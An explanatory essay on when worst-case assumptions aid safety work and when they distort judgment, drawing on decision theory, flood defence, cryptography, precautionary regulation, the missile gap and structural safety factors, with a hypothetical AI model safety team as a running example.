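# When pessimistic assumptions help safety work and when they distort judgment

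## What is the difference between assuming the worst and believing it?

Deliberate pessimism is the practice of planning for things to go worse than you expect, even if you expect them to go well. Engineers who design bridges, dikes and reactors work this way, as do computer security specialists and many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The practice differs from a gloomy temperament and from what psychologists call defensive pessimism, a strategy for turning anxiety into preparation.

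Suppose a company's safety team tests a new AI model before release and estimates a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous. To work out what protection would be enough, the engineers assume the model is dangerous and design for that case. They add a safeguard, a filter that blocks hazardous requests.

The 10 percent estimate is a belief. "Suppose it is dangerous" is a working assumption, which nobody on the team has to believe. Adding the filter is an action. An outsider who saw only the filter, or overheard only the design meeting, might conclude that the team thinks the model is dangerous, when the team thinks it is probably safe.

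### The belief: 10 percent

Philosophers often treat a degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1 and tie it to betting. On the standard approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who is 75 percent sure that a restaurant is open should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. Likewise, a member of the safety team who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is dangerous should pay at most ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is. Hearing the engineers at the design meeting vividly describe what a dangerous model could do gives her no reason to pay more.

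A team's estimates are calibrated if the events it gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If a calibrated team gave each of a hundred models a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, about ten would prove dangerous. Nobody can check calibration on a single model, because it takes a record of many forecasts. For a new kind of danger that record may be short or missing, so the team's 10 percent may be a poor estimate even if it is the best available.

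A conservative estimate deliberately favors the cautious side of the evidence. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986), an article on how American agencies regulate health risks, gives an example in which scientists are 90 percent sure that a chemical causes one cancer per 100,000 people but see a 10 percent chance that the true figure is ten per 100,000. Most agencies of the time would have used the higher figure. The expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9 per 100,000. That is about a fifth of the conservative estimate and nearly double the most likely figure. The expected value already includes the worse possibility in proportion to its probability. Using only the most likely figure would be careless because it leaves that possibility out.

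### The assumption: "suppose it is dangerous"

Philosophers call what the engineers do in their meeting acceptance, which means taking something for granted in a particular piece of planning or inquiry. In *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context*, first published in 1992, Bratman (2009) argued that beliefs are not the only attitudes that guide practical reasoning. In one of his examples, which Lennertz (2022) retells in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, subcontractors on a construction project quote price ranges, and the planner budgets for the top of each range. If ten of them each quote $8,000 to $12,000, the plan allows for $120,000, even though the planner might bet on a final bill near $100,000.

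Each $12,000 figure is a worst-case assumption. It gives an unknown its most harmful plausible value for planning, and the planner need not believe it. An assumption accepted in this way need not be pessimistic. A lawyer may accept for professional purposes that a client is not guilty while privately thinking otherwise.

Bratman drew four contrasts between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at truth, while practical needs can be a good reason to accept something. People cannot normally decide what to believe, but they can often decide what to accept. A belief should hold from one setting to the next, whereas what someone accepts can reasonably change with the task. And a person's beliefs should all fit together, but the things she accepts in different settings need not. The engineers can therefore suppose that the model is dangerous, and the finance staff can suppose that it will ship on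 schedule, without contradicting each other. The team would contradict itself if it told its board that the probability of the model being dangerous was 10 percent and told a regulator, on the same evidence, that it was 60 percent.

It is also possible to believe something without assuming it. A climber may believe that a ladder is stable but still not take that for granted until she has checked it, because so much depends on it. Similarly, the safety team is 90 percent sure that its model is harmless but doesn't take that for granted.

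Accepting a claim is more than imagining it, because acceptance brings a readiness to act, and careless choices of what to accept can cost money. Lennertz discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Adam Elga about someone whose confidence in rain tomorrow is vague, anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. She can take either or both of two bets. The first wins $15 if the day is dry and loses $10 if it rains; the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it is dry. Taking both guarantees her $5. If she assumes the worst about each bet separately, she puts rain at 80 percent for the first, which gives an expected loss of $5, and at 10 percent for the second, which gives an expected loss of $7.50. She then turns both down and gives up the guaranteed $5. Elga thinks this is irrational. The philosopher Sarah Moss replies that it can be reasonable if the person has really changed her mind between the two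 offers. That defence does not help a planner who picks a new worst case for each decision merely out of caution. The worst value of an unknown depends on the decision, so worst-case assumptions that look prudent one at a time can add up to a bad plan.

### The action: when a safeguard pays

Whether the filter is worth adding depends on the team's probability and on two other numbers. Let C be the cost of the filter, H the size of the harm, and p the probability that the harm occurs without it, and suppose that the filter prevents the harm completely. Without the filter the expected loss is p × H. With it, the company pays C for certain. The filter pays whenever p × H is greater than C, which is to say whenever

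p > C/H.

If C is 1 and H is 50, the threshold is 2 percent. At 10 percent, the company spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 5, which justifies the filter without any exaggeration. A filter that stopped only half of the harm would have a threshold of 4 percent, so it would still be worth using.

If the team had convinced itself that the danger was certain, it would have made the same decision, so the error would be hard to notice until the next proposal. That proposal might be a different safeguard that costs 20 and would also prevent the whole harm on its own. If the chance of harm is 10 percent, the safeguard costs four times the expected loss it averts, but a team that believed the harm was certain would consider it a bargain.

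Meteorologists have used this model since the 1960s to study when it is worth acting on a forecast. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, uses freezing days as an example. Frost comes on one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the damage it prevents, a ratio typical for users of weather warnings. Over a 30-day month, someone who never protects expects to lose the damage from one frost. Someone who protects every day, as though frost were always coming, spends three times that amount. With perfect forecasts, the expected cost would be a tenth of the damage from one frost. Real forecasts save less, but they still save money if they separate the days when the chance of frost is above 10 percent from the days when it is below. A forecaster who raised every probability "to be safe" would make those days harder to tell apart.

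Buying fire insurance can be sensible even when it costs more than the expected loss. Nichols and Zeckhauser describe homeowners who pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire. The expected loss is $100, and C/H is 0.2 percent, twice the probability of a fire, so the policy fails the test if H is just the price of the house. But losing a house can hurt a family by more than its price, and if the family counts the loss as equivalent to more than $200,000, the policy passes. The family raises H, the badness of the outcome, and leaves p unchanged, so it doesn't have to believe that a fire is any more likely.

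Stephenson finds something similar for weather warnings. In his example, a user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8 percent of frost-free days, while a user with the same forecasts who mainly wants to avoid the rare ruinous month should accept them on about 23 percent.

### How much protection to add

The filter in the example is either on or off, but a flood barrier can have any height, so its designers need to know how high to build it as well as whether to build it.

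The Netherlands faced this question after the flood of February 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people there. TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter, reproduces the figures that the government's committee of experts used for South Holland. On the committee's approximate curve, the chance that the sea rises above a height of h metres in a given year is

e^(−(h − 1.96)/0.33).

A quantile is a height read off such a curve. The 0.95 quantile, or 95th percentile, is the height that the sea stays below in 95 years out of 100. Here it is 2.95 metres, and the average is 2.29 metres.

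Which quantile should the builders aim for? Suppose that each centimetre by which the barrier falls short costs c_u, and each centimetre of unneeded height costs c_o. Let F be the probability that the sea stays below the present top of the barrier. One more centimetre wastes c_o with probability F and saves c_u with probability 1 − F. It is worth adding as long as c_u × (1 − F) is greater than c_o × F. The builders should therefore stop at the height where

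F = c_u/(c_u + c_o).

If a shortfall costs 19 times as much as an excess, F is 19/20, so the right height for the barrier is the 95th percentile, which is 66 centimetres above the average. Those 66 centimetres are a safety margin, meaning protection beyond what the best estimate calls for. The margin comes entirely from the unequal costs, since the sea-level forecast is unchanged.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that with unequal linear penalties of this kind, the best single number is generally a quantile rather than the mean. He also shows why such a number needs a label. In a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the underlying process gave the true average for each day, and a "pessimist" always answered 0.05. The statistician did much better on squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist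 did slightly better on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), which rewards forecasts of the median. Nobody had told the statistician to forecast the median. Gneiting wants forecasters to know in advance which figure to supply or how they will be scored. Similarly, 2.95 metres is correct as the 95th percentile of high water but would be wrong if reported as the average.

In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) assumed that everything behind a dike is lost once the sea tops it, although a centimetre of water would not make that difference to a real dike. With damage of 24.2 billion guilders and each extra metre of dike costing about 40 million, his method gives a much greater height than the 19 to 1 ratio does. Politicians later settled on a less demanding standard. The heights below all come from the same curve.

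| Height | Chance that the sea exceeds it in a year | Reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.29 m | 37 percent | The average |
| 2.95 m | 5 percent | A shortfall costs 19 times as much as an excess |
| 5.00 m | 1 in 10,000 | The political decision |
| 5.83 m | 1 in 125,000 | Lowest total of building cost and expected damage |

The curve gives no height for the worst case, because every height on it has some chance of being too low. A committee that the Dutch government appointed in 1940 concluded that floods have no absolute upper limit. A worst-case assumption therefore has to specify the most harmful *plausible* value, and people can disagree about what that is. Van Dantzig faced this problem with half a dozen poorly known quantities, including the rate at which the dikes were sinking and the value of the property behind them. Setting all of them to their worst realistic values gave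 a dike of 6.73 metres. He called that combination "rather pessimistic" and judged about 6.00 metres sufficient, based on several more reasonable combinations. He treated 6.73 metres as a useful outer bound rather than a forecast.

A margin also protects only against what the designers forecast. Later Dutch studies, which TU Delft cites, looked at river dikes designed for water levels with a 1 in 1,250 chance per year. They found that many had a chance of failing nearer 1 in 100, because the ground under or inside a dike can give way before the water reaches the top.

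### Two questions to keep apart

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) because he thought people in his field, himself included, were confusing several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. At the end, he reports a simpler distinction from Mary Phuong, who had commented on the piece. She asks when people should believe things will go badly because they in fact will, and separately when people should focus their efforts on the cases where things go badly.

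The answer to Phuong's question about belief depends on evidence about the world. An opponent searching for weak points would be a reason to answer yes, as would a high probability of trouble from any other source. Her question about effort depends on where work does the most good, and a person can decide to work on the bad cases without thinking them likely.

Shlegeris gives the example of a cryptographer who designs a way to send private messages and assumes that an eavesdropper reads everything. If a critic calls this unrealistically pessimistic, the cryptographer can agree that usually nobody is listening. The assumption is still convenient, because a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works in every easier situation. Someone who actually believed that a spy was reading the messages would instead need to show the critic evidence of the spy.

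The safety team, which puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 10 percent, does not believe that it is, but still considers precautions worth the effort. The team has to keep checking both judgments. If further tests lowered its estimate to 1 percent, the filter with the 2 percent threshold would no longer be worth using, and the engineers could not discover this by assuming again that the model is dangerous.

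## When is it right to plan for the worst case instead of estimating the odds?

Replacing an estimate with a worst-case assumption is most justified when an opponent picks the outcome, because past frequencies are then a poor guide to what comes next. A burglar, for example, looks for the open window. A committee planning a dike can weigh the cost of building against the odds of a flood, because storms don't seek out the dike's lowest stretch and past surges are therefore a fair guide to future ones.

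### An opponent changes which odds count

Suppose a program misbehaves on one input in a million. If customers give it 1,000 random inputs, the probability that at least one of them sets off the flaw is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,

or about 0.1 percent. An attacker who tries a million random inputs has a chance of about 63 percent. An attacker who can work out the trigger from the program's code needs a single input and succeeds almost surely. The flaw is equally rare in all three cases.

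The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a more extreme version in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a fictional dialogue that the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2017. A system accepts one kilobyte at a time, which allows about 10^2,400 inputs, and 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Random testing at a billion inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the system might find one in an afternoon.

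The defender still has to estimate odds, but they are the odds that a capable attacker will look for the flaw, rather than the odds that ordinary use will trigger it. If the fix costs 1 and an exploit would do 50 of harm, the threshold for acting is again a 2 percent probability of harm. Ordinary use gives a probability of 0.1 percent, which is too low to justify the fix. If there is one chance in ten that a capable attacker takes an interest, the probability rises to about 10 percent and the fix is well worth making. The rarity of the bad inputs hardly affects this higher estimate. It depends on whether anyone will look for them and how skilled they are, which defenders often know little about. It also changes with the defence. Once a bank reinforces its front door, burglars try the back, so the old break-in figures no longer apply.

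Security designers therefore write down a threat model, a statement of who or what might cause harm, how, and with what resources. They assume the worst about the threats in the model, but they still have to judge likelihood when deciding which threats to include. A neighbourhood bakery, for example, does not plan for an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long assumed the worst about what an enemy knows. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published the rule now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires a military cipher to remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, said the standard assumption in his part of the agency was that serial number 1 of any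 new device went to the Kremlin.

A designer can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and assume the enemy knows how a device works without believing this is true of every device. The assumption is useful because some secrets are much easier to replace than others. An army can issue a new key the same day one is captured, but if its security depended on a secret machine design, one captured machine would force it to replace them all. The designer therefore makes security depend only on the key, which is the easiest secret to change. Governments often keep their ciphers for classified material secret anyway, as an extra layer, which is consistent with the principle as long as the ciphers would remain secure if the enemy learned how they worked.

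Kerckhoffs also limited his pessimism by assuming that the enemy knew everything about a cipher except the key. If he had assumed the enemy knew the key too, every cipher would have failed, and the test would not have shown which ciphers were better.

### Ordinary paranoia and security mindset

A programmer worries that an attacker will read the file of users' passwords, so she puts it in a protected part of the disk. Then she encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. If she is really worried, she encrypts that key too, and so on until there are seven keys in seven places. Yudkowsky calls this ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one.

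The seven hiding places do not fail independently, because an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven keys the same way. If each has a 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that all seven fail together could be close to 10 percent, whereas it would be one in ten million if the failures were independent. Each new piece of hiding code may also contain the bug that lets the attacker in.

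The better solution is for the computer to store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what she types and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file still has no password to type. The designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the disk, although she still protects it as a second line of defence.

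This is an example of security mindset, the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail and what argument shows that they cannot. In the short reference article *Security Mindset*, abramdemski writes that such an argument needs as few assumptions as possible, near certainty about each, and a conclusion that amounts to a meaningful guarantee. Each added assumption is another way for the argument to fail. Ten independent assumptions that are each 95 percent likely have only about a 60 percent chance of all being true, while two that are each 99 percent likely have a 98 percent chance.

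Security mindset does not require high estimates of danger. The MIRI dialogue retells the story of companies that sent email from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered it and began to receive the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or details of military bases in Iraq. A programmer with ordinary paranoia might have thought of this and judged it too unlikely to deal with. A programmer with security mindset could have agreed that it was unlikely, but would have used an address the company controlled after noticing that the design relied on those messages going nowhere.

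Yudkowsky wrote the dialogue with advanced AI in mind, and some of its claims are too sweeping. For example, it offers no data for its claim that people without this mindset always fail to secure a complex system. Its comparison between hashing a password and hiding seven keys is convincing without data.

### A margin added early: 1024-bit RSA

RSA is a widely used method of encrypting and signing messages. Each user publishes a very large number, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor the number into those primes can read the user's messages and forge her signature. Longer numbers are harder to factor, so the number's length in bits, called the key length, is a safety margin.

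In 2011 NIST, the American standards agency, told federal agencies to stop creating signatures with 1024-bit RSA keys by the end of 2013. The largest RSA number that anyone had publicly factored had 768 bits. By the usual formula for the best known method, factoring a 1024-bit number takes roughly a thousand times as much work. The order might have seemed excessive if judged only by demonstrated attacks.

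In 2020 the public factoring record reached 829 bits. By the same formula, a 1024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, so the gap between the record and 1024 bits had shrunk considerably. Agencies that followed NIST's timetable had stopped signing with 1024-bit keys about six years earlier.

NIST could justify requiring longer keys without predicting when somebody would break a 1024-bit key. Intelligence services do not publish their factoring records, so public results give only a lower bound on what an opponent can do. An opponent can also store encrypted messages today and read them when the mathematics or the hardware improves. Replacing keys across a government takes years, so waiting for a demonstration would have meant starting too late. Longer keys also mainly required some extra computation. The same margin would have been much harder to justify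 if each key had cost as much as a new building.

### Maximin, with and without an opponent

The simplest formal rule for planning around the worst case is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of the probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the rule with a small table of payoffs. The last column, added here, shows the worst result in each row.

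| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious plan | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Bold plan | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin picks the cautious plan, because 6 is better than 5. Whether that is sensible depends on who chooses the scenario.

Suppose an opponent chooses the scenario, and every point you gain is a point he loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Whichever plan you choose, he does better with Scenario 2, so you will never get the 15 and are choosing between 6 and 5. If no fixed choice is safe, as when one guard must cover two doors, the guard can choose at random, using maximin to set the probability of each door. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any finite two-player zero-sum game, the average amount a player can guarantee himself this way is also the most a competent opponent will let him have, so planning for the worst case sacrifices nothing against such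 an opponent.

If the weather determines which scenario occurs, and Scenario 1 has a probability of 99 percent, the cautious plan is worth 6.99 on average and the bold plan 14.9. The cautious plan has the higher average only if the chance of Scenario 2 is above 8/9, or about 89 percent, but a planner using maximin would choose it whatever the odds.

The economist Harsanyi (1975) made the same point in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* with a choice of jobs. You live in New York and have two offers, a tedious and badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. To take the Chicago job you must fly there tomorrow, and the plane might crash. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death, so under maximin you should stay, however safe the plane and however wonderful the job. Someone who lived by this rule could never cross a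 street or drive over a bridge. Harsanyi thought the basic trouble was letting misfortunes govern behaviour completely, no matter how unlikely they were.

He also assumed, for simplicity, that you had no chance of dying soon if you stayed in New York. Without that assumption, both jobs have the same worst outcome, and maximin can't be used to choose between them. So the rule gives an answer only after someone has judged which dangers are too improbable to count.

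### When nobody knows the odds

Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in a theory of justice. Rawls did not recommend it as a general rule. He thought it suited special circumstances, and in 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned his conditions into a precautionary principle for environmental policy. In Gardiner's version, maximin is reasonable if:

- nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
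- the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept;
- the threats are realistic.

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's illustration, in which one option will either give you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either give you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the chances, the second seems obviously right. The job in Chicago fails these conditions, because airlines have good accident statistics and the excellent job is a gain you care about. The retirement of 1024-bit RSA meets them fairly well, because nobody outside the intelligence services knew what those services could factor, a shorter key offered little benefit, and forged government signatures would have been intolerable.

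Few disputes over regulation are so easy. Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein, a legal scholar who has also worked on regulation in government, replies that a maximin policy on climate would mean much higher energy prices, which would increase poverty and unemployment, so the stakes on the other side are not small. Elsewhere he suspects that the argument is trivial, since people should obviously spend a dollar to remove an unknown risk of catastrophe. He also notes that defenders of maximin once used genetically modified crops and nuclear power as examples, and that these examples now look badly out of date. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing that no single principle of the kind Gardiner proposed captures what people mean by precaution.

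Sunstein defends maximin against a common objection among economists, that only someone with infinite risk aversion would use it. The objection assumes that the chooser has probabilities and is ignoring them, so it doesn't apply when there are none. He doubts that this happens often, because regulators can usually give at least a range, such as 1 to 5 percent.

In *Maxmin expected utility* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a rule for a person who cannot settle on one probability. She works with a set of probabilities and calculates each option's expected value under every one of them. She then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

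In the table above, if Scenario 1 has probability q, the cautious plan has an expected value of 6 + q and the bold plan 5 + 10q. If q could be anything from 5 to 50 percent, the cautious plan's lowest expected value is 6.05 and the bold plan's is 5.5, so she should choose the cautious plan. If further research narrows the range to between 20 and 50 percent, the lowest values become 6.2 and 7, and she should choose the bold plan. Evidence can therefore make her less cautious under this rule, which it never does under plain maximin. With a range from 0 to 100 percent, the rule gives the same answer as maximin, and with a single probability it maximises expected value.

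*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes a choice that is at least as good as the alternative under every probability in the set from one that only has the higher minimum expected value. When the range is 20 to 50 percent, the bold plan is at least as good under every probability, so anyone who accepts the range should agree with choosing it. With the wider range, the cautious plan only has the higher minimum, so a colleague could accept the same range and reasonably prefer the bold plan.

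Someone who applies the rule separately to each of the two bets on rain from the previous section gives up a guaranteed $5. A planner should therefore apply the rule to a whole plan, and should be able to explain why the set is as wide as it is.

People who can estimate the odds can still give bad outcomes extra weight without letting them decide everything. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a range of attitudes to risk is reasonable. In one version of her approach, a person multiplies the extra benefit of a good outcome by the square of its probability, so a 10 percent chance of success gets a weight of only 1 percent. For example, someone might be choosing between law school, with a nearly certain modest success, and music school, with a 10 percent chance of a success ten times as good. The two are almost equal in expected value, but under this weighting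 she clearly prefers law school. Buchak thinks it would be unreasonable for her not to pursue music if her chance of succeeding as a musician were 98 percent.

The rules differ in how bad the odds must be before they favour the cautious plan in the table.

| Rule | When it picks the cautious plan |
|---|---|
| Expected value | The chance of Scenario 2 is above 89 percent |
| Buchak's rule with squared probabilities | The chance of Scenario 2 is above 67 percent |
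| Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule | The highest chance of Scenario 2 in the range is above 89 percent |
| Maximin | Always |

### Schneier's objections, with a real opponent

Schneier (2010), who did much to popularise the phrase "security mindset", wrote one of the best-known attacks on worst-case thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, an essay for CNN, he defined worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He made four objections to it, using examples that ranged from airport security to war and included both opponents and accidents of nature.

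He complained that worst-case thinking is only half of a cost-benefit analysis, because it counts what could go wrong but not what the precaution costs. That complaint still applies when there is an opponent. Payment companies face thieves constantly and still accept some fraud, because preventing all of it would cost more than it saves. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 payments of $100 a day, and 100 of them are fraudulent. A filter that stops 80 frauds also refuses 500 genuine payments. If each refusal costs the firm $5 in lost fees and annoyed customers, the filter costs $2,500 and saves $8,000. Catching the last 20 frauds might mean refusing another 5,000 genuine payments, which would cost $25,000 to save $2,000, so the firm does better to accept those frauds.

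Estimating average losses works well for a firm fighting fraud because each theft is small and the firm sees its losses every day. If the thieves change their methods, its losses will change and it can adjust its fraud filter. A government also faces opponents when it protects a signing key, but there a worst-case assumption works well, because a single theft could let the thief forge any number of documents before anybody noticed.

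Schneier also objected that worst-case thinking puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because it requires anyone who proposes an action to show that the worst case is impossible. He does think that people who propose a change should have to justify it, but they can do that by giving reasons. The objection is somewhat weaker when there is a real opponent. Someone who offers the army a new cipher should have to show that it is secure, and it isn't enough that nobody has broken it yet. But she only has to show that it withstands the attacks in the threat model. No one can show that nothing will ever go wrong, and a buyer who insisted on that would have to refuse every cipher, including the one already in use.

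His complaint that worst-case reasoning can support either side of an argument is harder to answer. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without it the country might run out of power. In 2010, flights through Icelandic volcanic ash might have crashed, but grounding them might have kept organs from reaching transplant patients. Before the invasion of Iraq, one worst case was that Saddam Hussein would use nuclear weapons, and another was that a war would spread violence across the Middle East. Iraq involved a real opponent, but that did not help anyone choose between the two. The cryptographer avoids this objection because a longer key takes little extra computation and creates no comparable danger.

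Finally, Schneier said that worst-case thinking rewards ignorance, because it replaces what people know with what they can imagine. That is a fair description of the programmer with seven keys, who adds precautions as she imagines more threats. But the programmer who stores hashes relies on the difficulty of reversing a particular function, which mathematicians have studied closely. She may know nothing about who will attack or how, but her design makes much of that ignorance harmless. Schneier's objection applies fully when planners have to estimate an opponent's strength and fill the gaps in their information with fears.

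### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. The strong form calls for regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, however weak the evidence and however high the cost, and he argued that every option carries some such danger. He did not object to milder forms, which say only that governments need not wait for certainty before they act.

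One of his examples was arsenic in American drinking water. The government proposed lowering the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. A strong precautionary principle seems to require the lower limit. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency warned that the cost had forced some local water companies to close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic in them, so the principle seems to rule out the lower limit too. Similarly, slow approval of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps them from getting good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal.

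According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of precaution reply that hardly anyone holds the principle in this form, since most versions apply only to serious harms. They add that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that somebody has to compare the dangers on each side, which was Sunstein's main demand.

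Maximin can guide a choice, since it picks the option whose worst case is least bad, but following it can be expensive. Sunstein imagines a society facing many hazards that could be catastrophic, with unknown odds, and as many others that are very bad and quite likely. It could remove any one of them at a high price. If it follows maximin, it spends its money on the unknown catastrophes and may have nothing left for the rest, including a hazard with a 90 percent chance of happening. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation, though attractive in some circumstances.

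Planning for the worst case is easier against a real opponent, but designers still have to estimate some odds. A threat model lists particular attackers and what they want, so a designer does not have to guard against every conceivable harm. But security measures also create risks. A hospital that locks its records tightly enough to stop any thief may also keep out a doctor in an emergency. To weigh one failure against the other, its designers need to estimate how often each would happen.

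### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate, with very little evidence, how many such missiles the Soviets would soon have. Politicians and journalists began to warn of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour.

In a December 1957 National Intelligence Estimate, U.S. intelligence agencies jointly predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 10 prototype intercontinental missiles by around the middle of 1959. In August 1958, they judged that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after the United States had begun photographing Soviet territory from satellites,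 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets actually had about four operational missiles, while the United States had dozens.

The figure of 500 was what Soviet factories could build if the leadership made missiles its priority. It had some merit as a planning assumption, since a surprise attack would have been catastrophic. In public debate, people came to treat it as an estimate of what the Soviets were actually building. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his country was turning out missiles like sausages. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, tended to give the highest estimates, while Army and Navy intelligence thought by 1961 that the Soviets had only a few.

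Worst-case reasoning worked for Kerckhoffs and failed for the Americans, who also faced a real opponent, because they used it for different purposes. Kerckhoffs used it to test a design, and a cipher that is secure against a well-informed enemy is also secure against an ignorant one. The Americans used it to decide how many missiles to build, and the right number depended on how many the Soviets had. Unlike ciphers, missiles also threaten the other side.

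A simple game shows how that can cause trouble. Two countries each decide whether to build more missiles. The payoffs to one country are below, and its rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, so this is not a zero-sum game. But a country using maximin compares only the worst result of each choice, which is 0 for holding back and 2 for building. Both countries therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each. A country that estimated the odds would hold back if it thought its rival had more than a two-thirds chance of doing the same. Its own decision affects that chance, since a rival who sees new missiles has more reason to build. A country that wrongly assumes a peaceful rival will build can therefore cause it to build, and both may then think that events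 have proved them right.

The sequence of events in the 1960s arms race fits the game well, although the race had many causes, including Soviet leaders' own ambitions. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even though the gap it had feared did not exist. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly announced how far ahead the United States was. The next year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, within reach of the United States, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for the American lead. Schneier warned of this kind of danger when he said that people who act as if a gun is about to go off can cause an escalation.

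Some precautions protect a country without giving its rival as much reason to build. In the late 1950s the Air Force began to spread its bombers over more bases and keep some ready to take off at short notice, so that a surprise attack would destroy fewer of them. Suppose such measures raise the country's payoff in the game from 0 to 1.5 when it holds back and its rival builds. Holding back is then the better choice if the country thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above one third, instead of two thirds as before.

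## Does it matter whether caution goes into the design or into the estimate?

In 1958, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviet Union might soon have 500 missiles. They had built their caution into the estimate, and many people took it for a forecast. Structural engineers usually estimate the load on a beam as accurately as they can, then put their caution into the design by making the beam stronger than the estimate requires.

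An engineer working alone on one beam can get the same result by putting caution into the design or into the estimate. If she expects a load of 100 tonnes, she can design for 150, or she can record 150 as the expected load and design for that. The second method causes problems when someone else uses her figure. A colleague who takes 150 as the expected load and adds the usual 50 percent will design for 225.

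### What a factor of safety leaves out

A structure's factor of safety is its strength divided by the load it is expected to carry. American rules set it at 1.5 for airliners, so the structure must carry one and a half times the highest load designers expect in service without breaking. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a test 777 upwards until they broke, at 1.54 times that load.

A factor of 1.5 is easy to check, but it does not tell anyone how likely the structure is to fail. That also depends on how much strength and load vary. Suppose that beams of a certain type have an average strength of 150 and carry an average load of 100. Strength has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15, and load has one of 20. A beam fails if the load exceeds its strength, so the important quantity is the gap between them. The gap averages 50. If strength and load vary independently, its standard deviation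 is

√(15² + 20²) = 25.

The reliability index is the average gap divided by this spread, here 50/25 = 2. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 2.3 percent, which is the chance that the gap falls more than two standard deviations below its average.

Now suppose that better steelmaking and tighter control of loads halve both spreads. The standard deviation of the gap drops to 12.5, the index rises to 4, and the probability of failure falls to about 3 in 100,000. Failure is about 700 times less likely, yet the factor of safety is still 1.5. Other combinations give the same probability of failure with quite different factors:

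| Average strength | Average load | Standard deviations | Factor of safety | Reliability index | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 15 and 20 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3 percent |
| 150 | 100 | 7.5 and 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 125 | 100 | 7.5 and 10 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.3 percent |
| 200 | 100 | 30 and 40 | 2 | 2 | 2.3 percent |

A manufacturer with good quality control could make an equally safe product with less steel than a careless competitor, but a fixed safety factor requires both to use the same amount.

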